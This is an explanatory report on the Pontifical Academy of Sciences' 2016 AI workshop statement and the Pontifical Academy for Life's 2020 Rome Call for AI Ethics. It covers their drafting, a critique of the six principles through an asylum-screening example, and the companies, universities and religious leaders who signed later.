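# The Rome Call for AI Ethics and the two Vatican academies that work on AI

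## What are the two academies, and how does each work on AI?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary document of six principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which its first signatories signed in Rome on 28 February 2020. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's academy for bioethics and the defence of human life, wrote it and has since asked companies, governments, universities and religions to sign. Another Vatican body, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, had taken up AI more than three years earlier. It brought researchers to the Vatican for two days and published what they agreed on.

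A pontifical academy is essentially an honour society for scholars, as the Jesuit magazine America (2021) explained. The Vatican has ten of them. By keeping an academy, the pope shows the Church's support for a field of study and gains a group of experts in it. The academies are separate from the dicasteries, the departments of the Vatican's central administration, and do not govern anything.

### Members and authority

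The science academy is much older than the other. INTERS's *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2002), an entry in an online encyclopedia of religion and science, traces it to the Accademia dei Lincei, the "Academy of Lynxes", which the eighteen-year-old prince Federico Cesi founded in Rome in 1603 and which Galileo later joined. Cesi's academy closed after his death in 1630. Pius IX revived it in 1847, and Pius XI refounded it under its present name in 1936. Its goal, under its 1976 statutes, is to promote "the progress of the mathematical, physical and natural sciences" and to study the questions about knowledge that those sciences raise. In practice it also works on the ethics and politics of science, and most of its work on AI seems to belong to that area.

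The Pontifical Academy of Sciences has eighty ordinary seats, which members hold for life. Current members choose new ones for their scientific work and moral character, regardless of race or religion, and the pope then appoints them. In the summer of 2021, Francis appointed three Nobel laureates: the physicist Donna Strickland, the chemist Emmanuelle Charpentier and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. They joined twenty other laureates, by the magazine America's count. The Holy See pays the academy's costs, but according to INTERS, the academy plans its own work and religion plays no part in its deliberations.

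John Paul II founded the Academy for Life on 11 February 1994 to defend and promote the value of human life and the dignity of the person. Leo XIV approved its current rules, the *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Holy See Press Office, 2026), on 27 February 2026. The pope names up to seventy ordinary members after consulting the academy's governing council. They serve five-year terms, renewable until they turn eighty. They come from medicine, biology, theology, philosophy, law and related fields, and may be of any religion. New members must undertake to defend the value of life and the dignity of the person as the Magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, interprets them. INTERS's account of the science academy includes no such condition. A member who publicly and deliberately contradicts these principles can lose the title, and one who takes political office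 must step aside until the office ends.

Neither academy issues binding doctrine. The Academy for Life's tasks under its statute are to study, educate and inform. It holds an annual assembly, convenes working groups, runs conferences and publishes the results, but no article makes those results binding on Catholics. An ecclesiastical adviser has the job of checking that the academy's pronouncements conform to Catholic doctrine. The post stays empty whenever the president or the chancellor is a cleric, and the current president is an archbishop. The science academy's statutes, as quoted by INTERS, list similar activities: plenary sessions, meetings, research, conferences and publications. If a text from either academy repeats a binding teaching, that teaching binds Catholics because a pope or the bishops taught it. On a subject as new as AI, an academy's text gets most of its authority from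 who wrote it and how good its arguments are.

### The 2016 workshop

The clearest example of the science academy's method is "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence", a workshop held on 30 November and 1 December 2016 at the academy's seat, the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican Gardens. Werner Arber, a Protestant biologist who was then the academy's president, told reporters that AI was not his own area, but that the academy's task was "to follow all actual developments in the field of natural sciences". So it invited people who were building the technology. Angelus News (2016) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, spoke about progress towards artificial general intelligence, and that Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist and member of the academy, spoke about what consciousness is and whether machines could have it.

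The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) sets out the participants' conclusions in about a page. Its twenty signatories include Hassabis; Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook; Manuela Veloso, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; the physicist Stephen Hawking; and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nine of the twenty worked in neuroscience, psychology or cognitive science, which may explain why the text has so much about learning and the brain. The only cleric who signed was Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, the academy's chancellor, and the statement contains nothing religious apart from the host's name.

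The signatories saw no evidence for "the imminent emergence of a run-away intelligence with a will of its own", and they judged that AI was far from human and lacked a general mathematical theory. LeCun told reporters more bluntly that whether robots would take over was a matter for philosophical discussion, because nobody had technology anywhere near powerful enough. These views were about the systems of 2016. By late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

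The signatories were much less cautious about jobs. They wrote, without citing a source, that "millions of jobs are being lost to computerized devices" and that gaps in income and knowledge were growing as a result. They worried that companies would own the AI and that its revenues might no longer reach everyone fairly. They also worried that military use could lead to a new and expensive arms race. They said nobody knew how everyday use of AI affected a child's developing brain, and they feared that adults who used it every day might lose the motivation to do things a machine does better.

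The first recommendations are that AI should serve the common good and narrow the poverty gap, that governments should prepare for a major industrial revolution, and that scientists and engineers bear a primary responsibility for the safety of what they design. The three proposals that follow are more specific.

One request was for "external civil boards" that would evaluate all AI technologies, including military ones, repeatedly and in the open. The signatories also welcomed the companies that had set up their own ethics and safety boards or joined non-profit groups working on standards. Two signatories who headed corporate laboratories had taken such steps themselves. Hassabis told reporters that he had established an ethics board at DeepMind, and LeCun said that he had helped set up a partnership on AI among Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

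They also asked for attention to the value functions that AI optimises. A value function here is the quantity a system is built to maximise, such as the score in a game or the number of minutes a visitor spends on a website. The system optimises that quantity and not the purpose behind it, so a careless choice can have what the signatories called "unexpected biases or inhuman consequences". Dehaene told reporters that a related goal, building machines that respect the law and morality, was extremely important but that nobody had yet achieved it.

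Finally, the signatories suggested that AI software might have to pass ethical and safety tests before release, much as vehicles go through crash tests. The tests could cover, for example, social impact and racial prejudice, which are concerns about ordinary uses of AI rather than runaway AI.

The statement's significance is debatable. A compulsory test before release was a strong proposal for 2016, when the industry's own solution was in-house boards, but the wording was weak. The statement said only that such tests "could become a prerequisite", and it did not specify who would run them, what score would count as a pass or who would sit on the civil boards. It was advice from a workshop, and the academy's part was largely done once it was published. No one committed to checking later whether governments or companies had followed it.

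### The science academy after 2016

The academy returned to AI with a workshop on "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy" in March 2018 and a conference on robotics, AI and humanity on 16 and 17 May 2019. *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence* (Gomes, 2019) describes a much wider programme than that of 2016. The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a separate body, joined as co-host, and the subjects ranged from health care and employment to farming and armed conflict. Participants were to ask how relations between people and robots might affect rich and poor countries, or the young and the elderly, differently. Springer published the papers in 2021 as a book, *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*.

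In September 2024 the academy's plenary assembly, the meeting of all its members, was about AI and the Anthropocene. The academician Paul Crutzen had used the latter term for an age in which human activity alters the whole planet. In his address, Francis warned about AI that manipulates public opinion, consumers and elections (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly*, 2024). He also said he was pleased that the academy was working "to propose appropriate regulations" for AI. He did not describe the proposals, but this goal is more definite than anything in the 2016 statement.

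The plenary of September 2026 had the theme "The Future of Science in a Changing World". Leo XIV addressed it on 24 September and began with AI (*To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, 2026). He hoped AI would improve diagnosis, strengthen food and energy systems and deepen our understanding of the universe. The dangers he named included surveillance, discrimination, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the energy and water that AI systems consume. He said that every technology reflects some idea of the human person and of society, so greater technical power calls for a matching growth in responsibility. A large part of the address then dealt with climate change, and he welcomed the academy's series of summits on climate resilience over the previous two years. AI is one of several subjects the academy works on, and the attention it receives varies with the programme.

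Other institutions sponsored or hosted some AI meetings that are easily mistaken for the science academy's. According to Arc, the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences and Notre Dame Law School sponsored "Digital Rerum Novarum", a two-day conference in October 2025 on AI, peace and social justice, named after Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour. The Academy for Life hosted a group of AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026.

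### How the Academy for Life came to AI from bioethics

The Academy for Life began in 1994 with a focus on bioethics and took up AI later. Its first president, the geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, had members sign a declaration that "every human being is a person" and remains the same human being from embryo to death, according to Catholic News Agency. In 2016 Francis appointed Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia as president and approved a new statute that dropped the declaration and ended lifetime membership. Some observers saw the reform, and some of the appointments that followed, as a break with John Paul II's legacy in bioethics. Francis always rejected that reading, according to Aleteia (2026). The statute that Leo XIV approved in 2026 keeps nearly all of the 2016 text. The main addition is a class of "supporters", who share the academy's aims, help with its activities and serve three-year terms.

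The Holy See Press Office's *Statute of the Pontifical Academy for Life* (2016) also made room for new subjects. Under it, the academy studies human dignity at every age, the quality of life and an "authentic 'human ecology'", meaning a restored balance between human beings and the rest of creation. AI does not appear in the 2016 or 2026 version, but the mandate is broad enough to include it.

The academy took up robotics before AI. In February 2019, in its twenty-fifth year, it held its assembly on "Roboethics. People, machines and health". Merlo (2019), in *Pope on artificial intelligence*, reported Francis telling the members that the accumulation of scientific potential does not always bring the results people hope for. In his opening address, quoted in the bookshop Libreria Coletti's notice of the proceedings, Paglia announced AI as the theme of the following year's workshop and said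 the academy wanted to approach it "with as much wide cooperation as possible". A year later, that cooperation took the form of a signed document, the Rome Call.

In his speech for the February 2020 assembly, the occasion of the Rome Call, Francis (2020) linked the academy's old subject, bioethics, to AI. He argued that the issues that had concerned the academy since its beginnings were returning in a new form, because the biological sciences were increasingly using AI and this was changing how people understand and manage living things. He also complained of an asymmetry in which "a select few" know everything about the rest of us while we know nothing about them. This concern about power extends beyond bioethics and applies to advertising companies as much as to hospitals.

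Paglia turned eighty in April 2025, and the following month Leo XIV replaced him with Renzo Pegoraro, a bioethicist who earned a medical degree before entering the seminary. Pegoraro had been the academy's chancellor since 2011 (Wooden, 2025), so he held that office throughout its work on AI.

The congress "AI and Medicine: The Challenge of Human Dignity", held in Rome from 10 to 12 November 2025, is a fair example of the academy's work under him. The academy organised it with FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic doctors' associations, and the participants were medical professionals, ethicists and theologians. According to Digital Watch's *Vatican gathers global experts on AI and medicine*, speakers warned against reducing a patient's care to data. The Pontifical Academy for Life and FIAMC's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025) argues that AI should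 not be judged by its performance alone, however spectacular, because its effect on personal and social relationships also counts. At the science academy in 2016, LeCun had told reporters about prototypes that beat human radiologists at spotting tumours. By the standard of the 2025 statement, such a system could outperform every radiologist and still fall short, for instance if it left the patient with nobody to talk to.

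In May 2026 the academy also held a conference on AI and human dignity at the Lateran Palace with the Mediterranean branch of Deloitte, the consulting firm. The bioethics academy held its meeting of 30 October 2026 jointly with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute's chairman, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, took part, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reported Russell as saying that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit there is a good chance that success would kill every human being. Ten years earlier, the experts at the science academy, including Hassabis, had seen no sign of anything like that. Russell spoke for himself, and Pegoraro, as host, said only that the meeting was valuable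 because it brought different perspectives into dialogue.

### Advice and signatures

After that meeting, talking to AI scientists no longer distinguishes one academy from the other, since both do it. Both also publish statements, including one the Academy for Life issued with the Catholic doctors in 2025, and both have seats on the Interdicasterial Commission on AI, the Vatican's new coordinating body.

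The science academy has not asked organisations to commit themselves. In its 2016 statement, the researchers at the meeting addressed governments and fellow scientists in general, each under his or her own name, and asked only that these readers take their advice seriously. Hassabis and LeCun are listed as professors, with their employers beside their names, but their signatures placed no obligation on Google or Facebook.

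The academy itself wrote the Rome Call, and it asks individual companies, governments, universities and religious bodies to sign. A scientist who signs a workshop statement only vouches for its contents, but a company that signs the Call says something about how it will behave, and outsiders can later compare its behaviour with what it signed. How strict that comparison can be depends on the wording of the six principles.

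## What does the Rome Call say, and how was it written?

The Rome Call grew out of conversations between Paolo Benanti and a senior Microsoft representative in Italy. Benanti is a Franciscan friar who trained as an engineer and teaches moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. The representative heard him give a speech on the ethics of AI in 2018. According to The Washington Post (2024), the two began meeting regularly and then brought in Archbishop Paglia, who wanted his academy to work on more than issues such as stem cell research. In *Father Paolo Benanti*, a 2023 episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast, Benanti recalled that Paglia had been his parish priest when he was a boy.

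Accounts of how the Rome Call began differ slightly. Two weeks before the signing, Paglia told La Repubblica (2020) that it was the companies that had called the academy. In an interview that Periódico Avenida (2025) carried, he said that Microsoft's head had come to him personally, worried about where the technology was going, and that the idea of a charter on ethics, education and law dated from 2019. Reuters' *Pope to endorse principles on AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM* reports that John Kelly III, then an executive vice president of IBM, traced the initiative to Pope Francis, who had asked whether AI would be available to everyone or would widen the gap between rich and poor. These accounts are compatible, and each man may have started with the part he saw.

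Smith met Francis for half an hour on 13 February 2019 and told him that technology needed "a human voice like that of the church", as America Magazine (2019) reported. Smith and Paglia also announced a prize of 6,000 euros for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics, and Smith said he would attend the academy's assembly on AI a year later. Vatican officials met IBM at one of its US research centres in September 2019.

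It is less clear how far the companies shaped the text. Benanti told Smith that he began to think about a manifesto "with Microsoft and other people" and that the drafting followed. McCormick (2020), in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, credited the drafting to the academy but added that Microsoft hosted its representatives and gave feedback while they were writing. None of these accounts records what the feedback changed. Benanti (2020) wrote in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano that the drafters deliberately avoided a one-sided or directly normative text because they wanted organisations and governments to share responsibility. Companies that outsiders would later judge by the Call therefore had some part in making it. Their involvement does not discredit the text, but it is relevant where the wording is soft.

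### The assembly and the signing

The academy's assembly ran from 26 to 28 February 2020. Its members met in private, and a two-day workshop, "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health", drew 356 participants from 41 countries, according to National Catholic Register's *Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM, Microsoft, Call for Ethical Use of AI* (2020). Medicine was a major topic of the workshop. Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bioengineering in Pisa, told reporters the day before that AI must not reduce a doctor's responsibility and that AI designers could learn from the law on informed consent.

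According to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020), Paglia said at the same briefing that the coming document was "not an official text of the Academy" but a set of shared commitments that the academy proposed. He added that the academy was not entering into exclusive industrial partnerships or sponsoring anything. In the same week, the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome, which belongs to the Holy See, announced that it would work with IBM to speed up the diagnosis of brain tumours.

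The signing took place on 28 February at a public event under the title "renAIssance", with the letters AI in capitals. Five people signed first, according to Rome Call's *The First Signatories*:

- Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, for the Pontifical Academy for Life
- Brad Smith, for Microsoft
- John Kelly III, for IBM
- Qu Dongyu, director-general of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO)
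- Paola Pisano, minister for innovation, for the Italian government

*In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) names David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, as a signatory, but he is not on the list. He attended and spoke. By Benanti's account, he praised the initiative and stressed that the European Union's institutions in Brussels urgently needed to have the same discussion.

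Francis did not sign either. He was unwell and cancelled his appearance, so Paglia read his speech, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (Francis, 2020). In it, the pope supported the signatories and called the document "an important step". He also said that it was not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and he wanted "intermediate social bodies" to express the ethical views of users and educators. The academy signed the document, though newspapers have often written that "the Vatican" did.

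### Ethics, education and rights

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long, with an introduction and three parts. Its argument doesn't mention God or the Church. It instead cites the authority of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and software companies can accept as readily as clergy can.

The part on ethics starts from the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. From this, the Rome Call concludes that technology must include every human being, have the good of humankind and of each person at its heart, and care for the planet. The environmental requirement is unusual for a text on AI, as Smith remarked to Benanti, and it extends to using AI for sustainable food systems, a natural interest of FAO. The Rome Call also says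 that AI must never be used to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable.

The education section is about as long as the ethics section, and most of it sets tasks for governments and schools. The Rome Call asks them to develop curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, to give the elderly access to offline services during the digital transition, and to use AI to help people with disabilities learn and take part in society. A software company could contribute to all of this, but the section contains no guidance on how to build a product.

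The Rome Call comes closest to law in its section on rights, which says that values and principles, and "in some cases, legal regulations", are indispensable for protecting people. It then introduces algorethics (which it spells "algor-ethics"), the practice of building ethical principles into an algorithm from the start of its development.

The term is usually credited to Benanti, whose own explanation of it is the most technical. He told reporters that machines already choose by values, but that these are "the numerical values of data", so ethics has to be expressed in numbers too. For example, a bank's software might maximise expected repayments while keeping approval rates for men and women within five percentage points of each other. A computer can enforce that limit, but a person has to decide that five points is acceptable and two is unnecessary, because no calculation settles that.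 Benanti seems aware of the difficulty, since he warned in the same talk that equations create an illusion that computers can solve human problems.

Francis used the word "algorethics" for something broader, a new discipline that would provide "a competent and shared review" of how people integrate technology into their lives. The Call uses it to mean the ethical use of AI, as its six principles define it. A company could therefore sign the Call taking algorethics to mean code, a review process, or just general good conduct.

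### The six principles

The sentence that introduces the principles is weaker than the descriptions given by the Call's promoters. It says that the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics, and a signatory that wanted to take on less than the promoters describe could point to that wording. Pegoraro and Curzel (2023), the academy's chancellor and the press officer of the foundation that promotes the Call, wrote in *Rome call for AI Ethics* that signatories "commit themselves" to the principles. Benanti told reporters that the two companies would be calling for the principles to be present in the products they develop and sell. On the day of the signing, Paglia said that joining had consequences for a company's costs (his statement is reproduced in Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022)).

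Each principle then gets a single sentence.

| Principle | Requirement in the Call | What a developer would have to do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Systems must "in principle" be explainable | Be able to give reasons for a result | Who must understand the reasons, and what "in principle" excuses |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit | Find out whom the system affects and design for them | Whose needs come first when they conflict |
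| Responsibility | Designers and deployers must proceed with responsibility and transparency | Keep track of decisions and answer for them | Who answers for which harm |
| Impartiality | Do not create or act according to bias | Look for unfair differences between groups and correct them | How to measure bias, and how much is too much |
| Reliability | Systems must be able to work reliably | Test the system | Any error rate, test or operating condition |
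| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Protect the system from attack and limit the use of data | Which data, for how long, and whether people other than users count |

The academy's booklet edition of the Call also restates the principles on a summary page, which says AI systems must be "understandable to all". This is a far stricter requirement than the main text's, which is that they be explainable in principle. An engineer can often show another engineer which inputs most influenced a result, and this might satisfy the main text, but a patient or a borrower would understand little of it. On the day of the signing, Kahn noted that the Call did not specify whether creators, users or the people affected must be able to understand an algorithm, and that some prominent researchers feared a strict rule would delay useful systems in medicine. Stuart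 Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, made a similar point to McCormick, saying that perhaps nobody will object to transparency, but two people who endorse it may mean very different things by it.

The summary of the Rome Call is more useful on responsibility than the main text. The summary requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does, while the main text requires only that designers and deployers proceed responsibly. A company could do so at every stage and still deny that it owed anything to a person its system had harmed.

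Reliability has the least content of the six principles, because no developer would disagree with it. In the main text, AI systems "must be able to work reliably", which the summary page shortens to "AI must be reliable". Kahn pointed out that researchers disagree about how to measure an algorithm's robustness.

This vagueness is defensible. One error rate could not suit both a film recommendation and a cancer diagnosis, and a document meant for governments, religions and companies has to be general. Smith told Benanti that no single document would answer every question of implementation, and described the Call as "a guidepost". Kelly told Reuters that about a third of the ethics questions IBM faced had no obvious answer. But the Call could have let each signatory choose its own numerical standards and required it to publish them. Because it did not, a reader has little to compare a product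 with.

### The more concrete passages

Outside its list of principles, the Call contains three passages that are easier to apply. The clearest is in the part on ethics, which says that each person "must be aware when he or she is interacting with a machine". Anyone can test a telephone service or a chatbot against that sentence. Benanti read it more strictly in L'Osservatore Romano, writing that interfaces must not deceive people by giving the machine a human appearance. A chatbot that says it is software but uses a human name and photograph would probably satisfy the Call's wording, but perhaps not Benanti's stricter reading.

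The Rome Call introduces the "duty of explanation" cautiously, saying only that it will be essential "to consider some form" of it. It then says more firmly that systems must be able to give individuals information about the logic behind a decision, and that people should be able to understand a system's purpose and objectives as well as its criteria. Including purpose is valuable because a shopper might otherwise learn that a website ranks products by past purchases without learning that the ranking exists to sell the shop's own brand. But the passage doesn't specify a deadline or form for the explanation, or a remedy for someone who receives a bad one.

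The signatories hold that "new forms of regulation must be encouraged" for technologies with a higher risk to human rights, and give facial recognition as their only example. Reuters led its report of the signing with this passage, in the version Fox Business published as *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation*. Although IBM and Microsoft signed a request for rules on their own industry, the text proposes no particular rule and prohibits no use. Kahn recalled that civil rights campaigners had criticised earlier AI principles for the same lack of prohibitions, because they wanted explicit bans on uses such as government surveillance by facial recognition.

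The examples also show the Call's age. Its drafters were thinking of systems that classify people and make decisions about them. The Call includes nothing specific about software that produces text or images, which the Hiroshima Addendum addressed in 2024.

### A worked example: screening asylum applications

Benanti's favourite illustration of algorethics is a machine that grants or refuses a bank loan. He used it, for instance, in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*. Asylum is a harder case. The Washington Post reports that Vatican officials raised concerns about systems such as those in Germany, where AI-based language tests have helped officials judge whether applicants are lying about where they come from.

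Suppose an asylum office records each applicant speaking for two minutes, and software uses the accent to estimate where the person grew up. Of 1,000 applicants who all tell the truth about where they grew up, 700 speak a widespread dialect and 300 speak a rare one. The software places 92% of the first group correctly and 70% of the second. It is right about 85% of the time overall, but its estimates conflict with the true accounts of 56 speakers of the widespread dialect and 90 speakers of the rare one.

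The principle of *responsibility* covers those who deploy a system as well as those who design it, so the office cannot tell a rejected applicant that the computer decided. The Call does not specify how the software company, the office and the individual official should divide the blame for a wrongful rejection. It also contains no right of appeal and no requirement that a human review the result.

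The Call gives no guidance on whether 85% is good enough for *reliability*. The figure might be acceptable if an official used the result as a reason to ask more questions, but terrible if the office rejected people because of it.

*Impartiality* looks easier to apply, since an error rate of 30% for one dialect and 8% for the other is surely the kind of bias the drafters had in mind. The engineers could reduce the gap by making the software less likely to contradict anyone who seems to speak the rare dialect, but it would then miss more false claims in that dialect. The Call does not settle whether this would be a correction or a new unfairness. A deeper difficulty is that the part on ethics forbids algorithms to discriminate by language or national origin, and this system's whole purpose is to sort people by language and origin. Asylum decisions do depend on where a person is from, so the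 drafters can hardly have meant to forbid all such sorting, but they give no test for telling legitimate sorting from discrimination.

*Inclusion* would require the office to think about applicants whom the software handles badly for other reasons, such as people who stutter or who grew up in a refugee camp among several dialects. The office could offer them another way to prove their origin, or collect more recordings and retrain the software. Either would fit the principle, and perhaps a promise to do one of them next year would too.

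Under *transparency* and the duty of explanation, applicants should learn that software analysed their speech, what it was checking and on what basis it reached its result. The software may report a probability without being able to show which sounds produced it. Benanti told reporters that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least. If the office used a simpler program that explained its results better but was right only 80% of the time, it would wrongly contradict about fifty additional truthful people in every thousand. The Rome Call's words "in principle" allow the office to choose either program.

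*Security and privacy* matter a great deal here because a leaked recording could reach the government the applicant fled. The office would clearly have to protect its files. But the principle refers to the privacy of "users", and the user of this software is arguably the official. The drafters' concern for vulnerable people suggests that they would want to protect the applicant too, but the principle does not explicitly include applicants.

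An office could deal with all of this conscientiously and still have to decide whether to use such software at all. Benanti raised a similar question with the press in 2020, asking what certainties people should have before they let a machine decide who deserves trust. The Call sets conditions for using AI, but apart from exploitation and discrimination it names hardly any use that its signatories must refuse.

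### Comparison with the 2016 statement

The science academy's experts had covered some of the same ground more briefly in 2016. Both texts warn about bias and call for AI to serve the common good. They differ more on who must act. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences had looked mainly to scientists, engineers and governments, while the Call spreads responsibility over the whole process "from design through to distribution and use". This is an improvement for cases like the asylum office, which doesn't design the system but decides how to use it. However, sharing a duty among everyone makes it harder to say who has neglected it.

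The older text is plainly stronger on testing by outsiders. Its signatories proposed civil boards and tests before release, and the Call has nothing like either. The Call's ethics by design is work that developers do themselves, and the consensus it seeks among politicians, researchers and non-governmental organisations is about principles, not about whether a given product meets them. New regulation might include outside tests, but the Call does not propose them. The idea of outside checks was familiar to people around the academy. Francis's "intermediate social bodies" resemble civil boards, and La Stampa (2020) reported that Paglia had recently argued for something similar.

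The Call does not mention military uses of AI. The experts of 2016 had warned of an arms race, but the Call has only a phrase about AI as a tool for building and maintaining international peace, and a demand for robust digital security. Kahn noted that Microsoft had recently won a contract to run much of the US military's computing, including AI applications for war fighting. No account of the drafting connects the contract with the omission.

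Neither text treats loss of control as an urgent danger. The 2016 text mentions runaway intelligence but sets it aside. The Call says only that technology should support human beings and not gradually replace them with systems that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human". Three days before the signing, Paglia went much further, telling reporters that humanity could now destroy itself through an "explosion of intelligence", as it could by nuclear or ecological means. Benanti, speaking after him, said that AI would not lead to the apocalypse but might lead to the end of the middle class.

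## Who has signed since 2020, and what did the religious signings add?

Since February 2020 the Rome Call has gained signatures from many universities, leaders from most of the large religions and three more big technology companies, but apparently no second government. The RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit that Pope Francis set up in 2021 to spread the Call, gives the terms for joining on its web page *Join Us*. It looks for organisations whose size, credibility and impact could speed up work on AI ethics in fields such as health, education and food safety, and which have done nothing incompatible with the principles. Signatories must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them to possible new signatories and report on what they do. In return they join a network and appear on the Call's website.

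### Universities, companies and smaller organisations

Eight universities signed in October 2022 at a summit at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana. They included Notre Dame itself, the University of Florida, the University of Johannesburg, the University of Navarra in Spain and SWPS University in Poland, according to the Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. Other universities took part but did not sign at the ceremony. A group of Latin American deans signed in September 2023. A dean usually heads a faculty rather than a whole university, so a dean's signature may commit less than a rector's.

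Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was the next large company to sign. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed in Rome on 24 April 2024 after an audience with Francis, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). The chip designer Qualcomm signed on 13 June 2025, as the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* announced.

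Salesforce, which sells business software, joined on 27 October 2025. In the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Archbishop Pegoraro said that a company of this kind could build ethics into the "DNA" of AI. Sabastian Niles, the company's president and chief legal officer, signed for it and mentioned Agentforce, its product for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The Call contains nothing specific about how much such programs may do before asking a person. By 5 December 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation had not announced another company on its home page.

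The newest signatories are much smaller. Between October 2025 and January 2026 the RenAIssance Foundation added GEDAI, the Ursuline Academy of Dallas (a Catholic girls' school), the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute, the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (a Shia Muslim organisation in the United States) and the Roya Institute for Global Justice. The Roya Institute presented its signature as part of its work for human rights and against discrimination. None of the five seems likely to give AI ethics the "decisive acceleration" set out in the joining terms, but a school is well placed to act on the Call's long section on education.

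### Who is absent

The companies that make the strongest AI models do not seem to have signed. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Press release* page announced no signings by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or the main Chinese developers between January 2023 and October 2025. When Salesforce joined, the academy gave Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as examples of "global technology leaders" that had already signed. A list of examples doesn't prove that Google and OpenAI hadn't signed, but a press officer would be very unlikely to leave them out.

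Individuals can endorse the Call, and most endorsers are academics. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Endorsers of the Rome Call* includes Daniel Sulmasy, who directs the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, and Jeff Kavanaugh, who heads a research institute at the Indian technology company Infosys. In March 2026 it listed nobody from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

Missing signatures are poor evidence of how these companies behave, since a developer may follow stricter rules of its own. But they do limit the Call's reach. A business that builds an agent on another developer's model can test the agent and label its output, but it usually cannot explain how the underlying model arrives at a result. Although Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, its signature does not commit OpenAI to anything.

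Italy's government seems to be the only one that has signed. Its minister for innovation signed in 2020 for a cabinet that left office a year later, and the press office's 2024 release on Cisco refers to "the then Italian government's Ministry of Innovation". The announcements of later signings mention FAO, universities, companies, individuals and religions, but no other state. The absence of other governments is a serious gap because the document asks for new regulation, which only public authorities can pass.

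### The Vatican in 2023 and Canterbury in 2024

Jewish and Muslim leaders signed at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, at an event called "AI Ethics: An Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call". The RenAIssance Foundation promoted it with the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In his welcome, quoted in the foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023), Archbishop Paglia connected the signing with an urgent need for "paths of peace, mutual respect, dialogue and community". Good relations between the religions were therefore part of the event's purpose, along with any effect on software.

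Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate, signed for the Jewish side. Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh bin Abdallah of the Abu Dhabi forum probably signed for the Muslim side, since he appears in the photograph of the signatories in Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023). Three days before the signing, the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics* (2023) had instead announced Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who headed the forum and chaired the UAE Fatwa Council, which issues opinions on Islamic law. Paglia signed as the Catholic representative, although his academy had been a signatory for almost three years.

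The companies also attended. Darío Gil of IBM reaffirmed his company's commitment, and in FAO's *AI Ethics* he argued that all of society's institutions, "including religious ones", would have to reason through the moral implications of technological advances.

Justin Welby, then archbishop of Canterbury, signed the Rome Call on 30 April 2024, six days after Cisco. Vatican News (2024) reported that signatories "commit to follow" the six principles, nearly the same words the Holy See had used for Cisco. Unlike Cisco, however, an archbishop has no products he could redesign to follow them.

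### Hiroshima, July 2024

The largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Academy for Life organised it with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate's commission for interfaith relations. *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the Holy See Press Office's advance notice, says they chose Hiroshima, which an atomic bomb destroyed in 1945, as "a powerful testament to the consequences of destructive technology".

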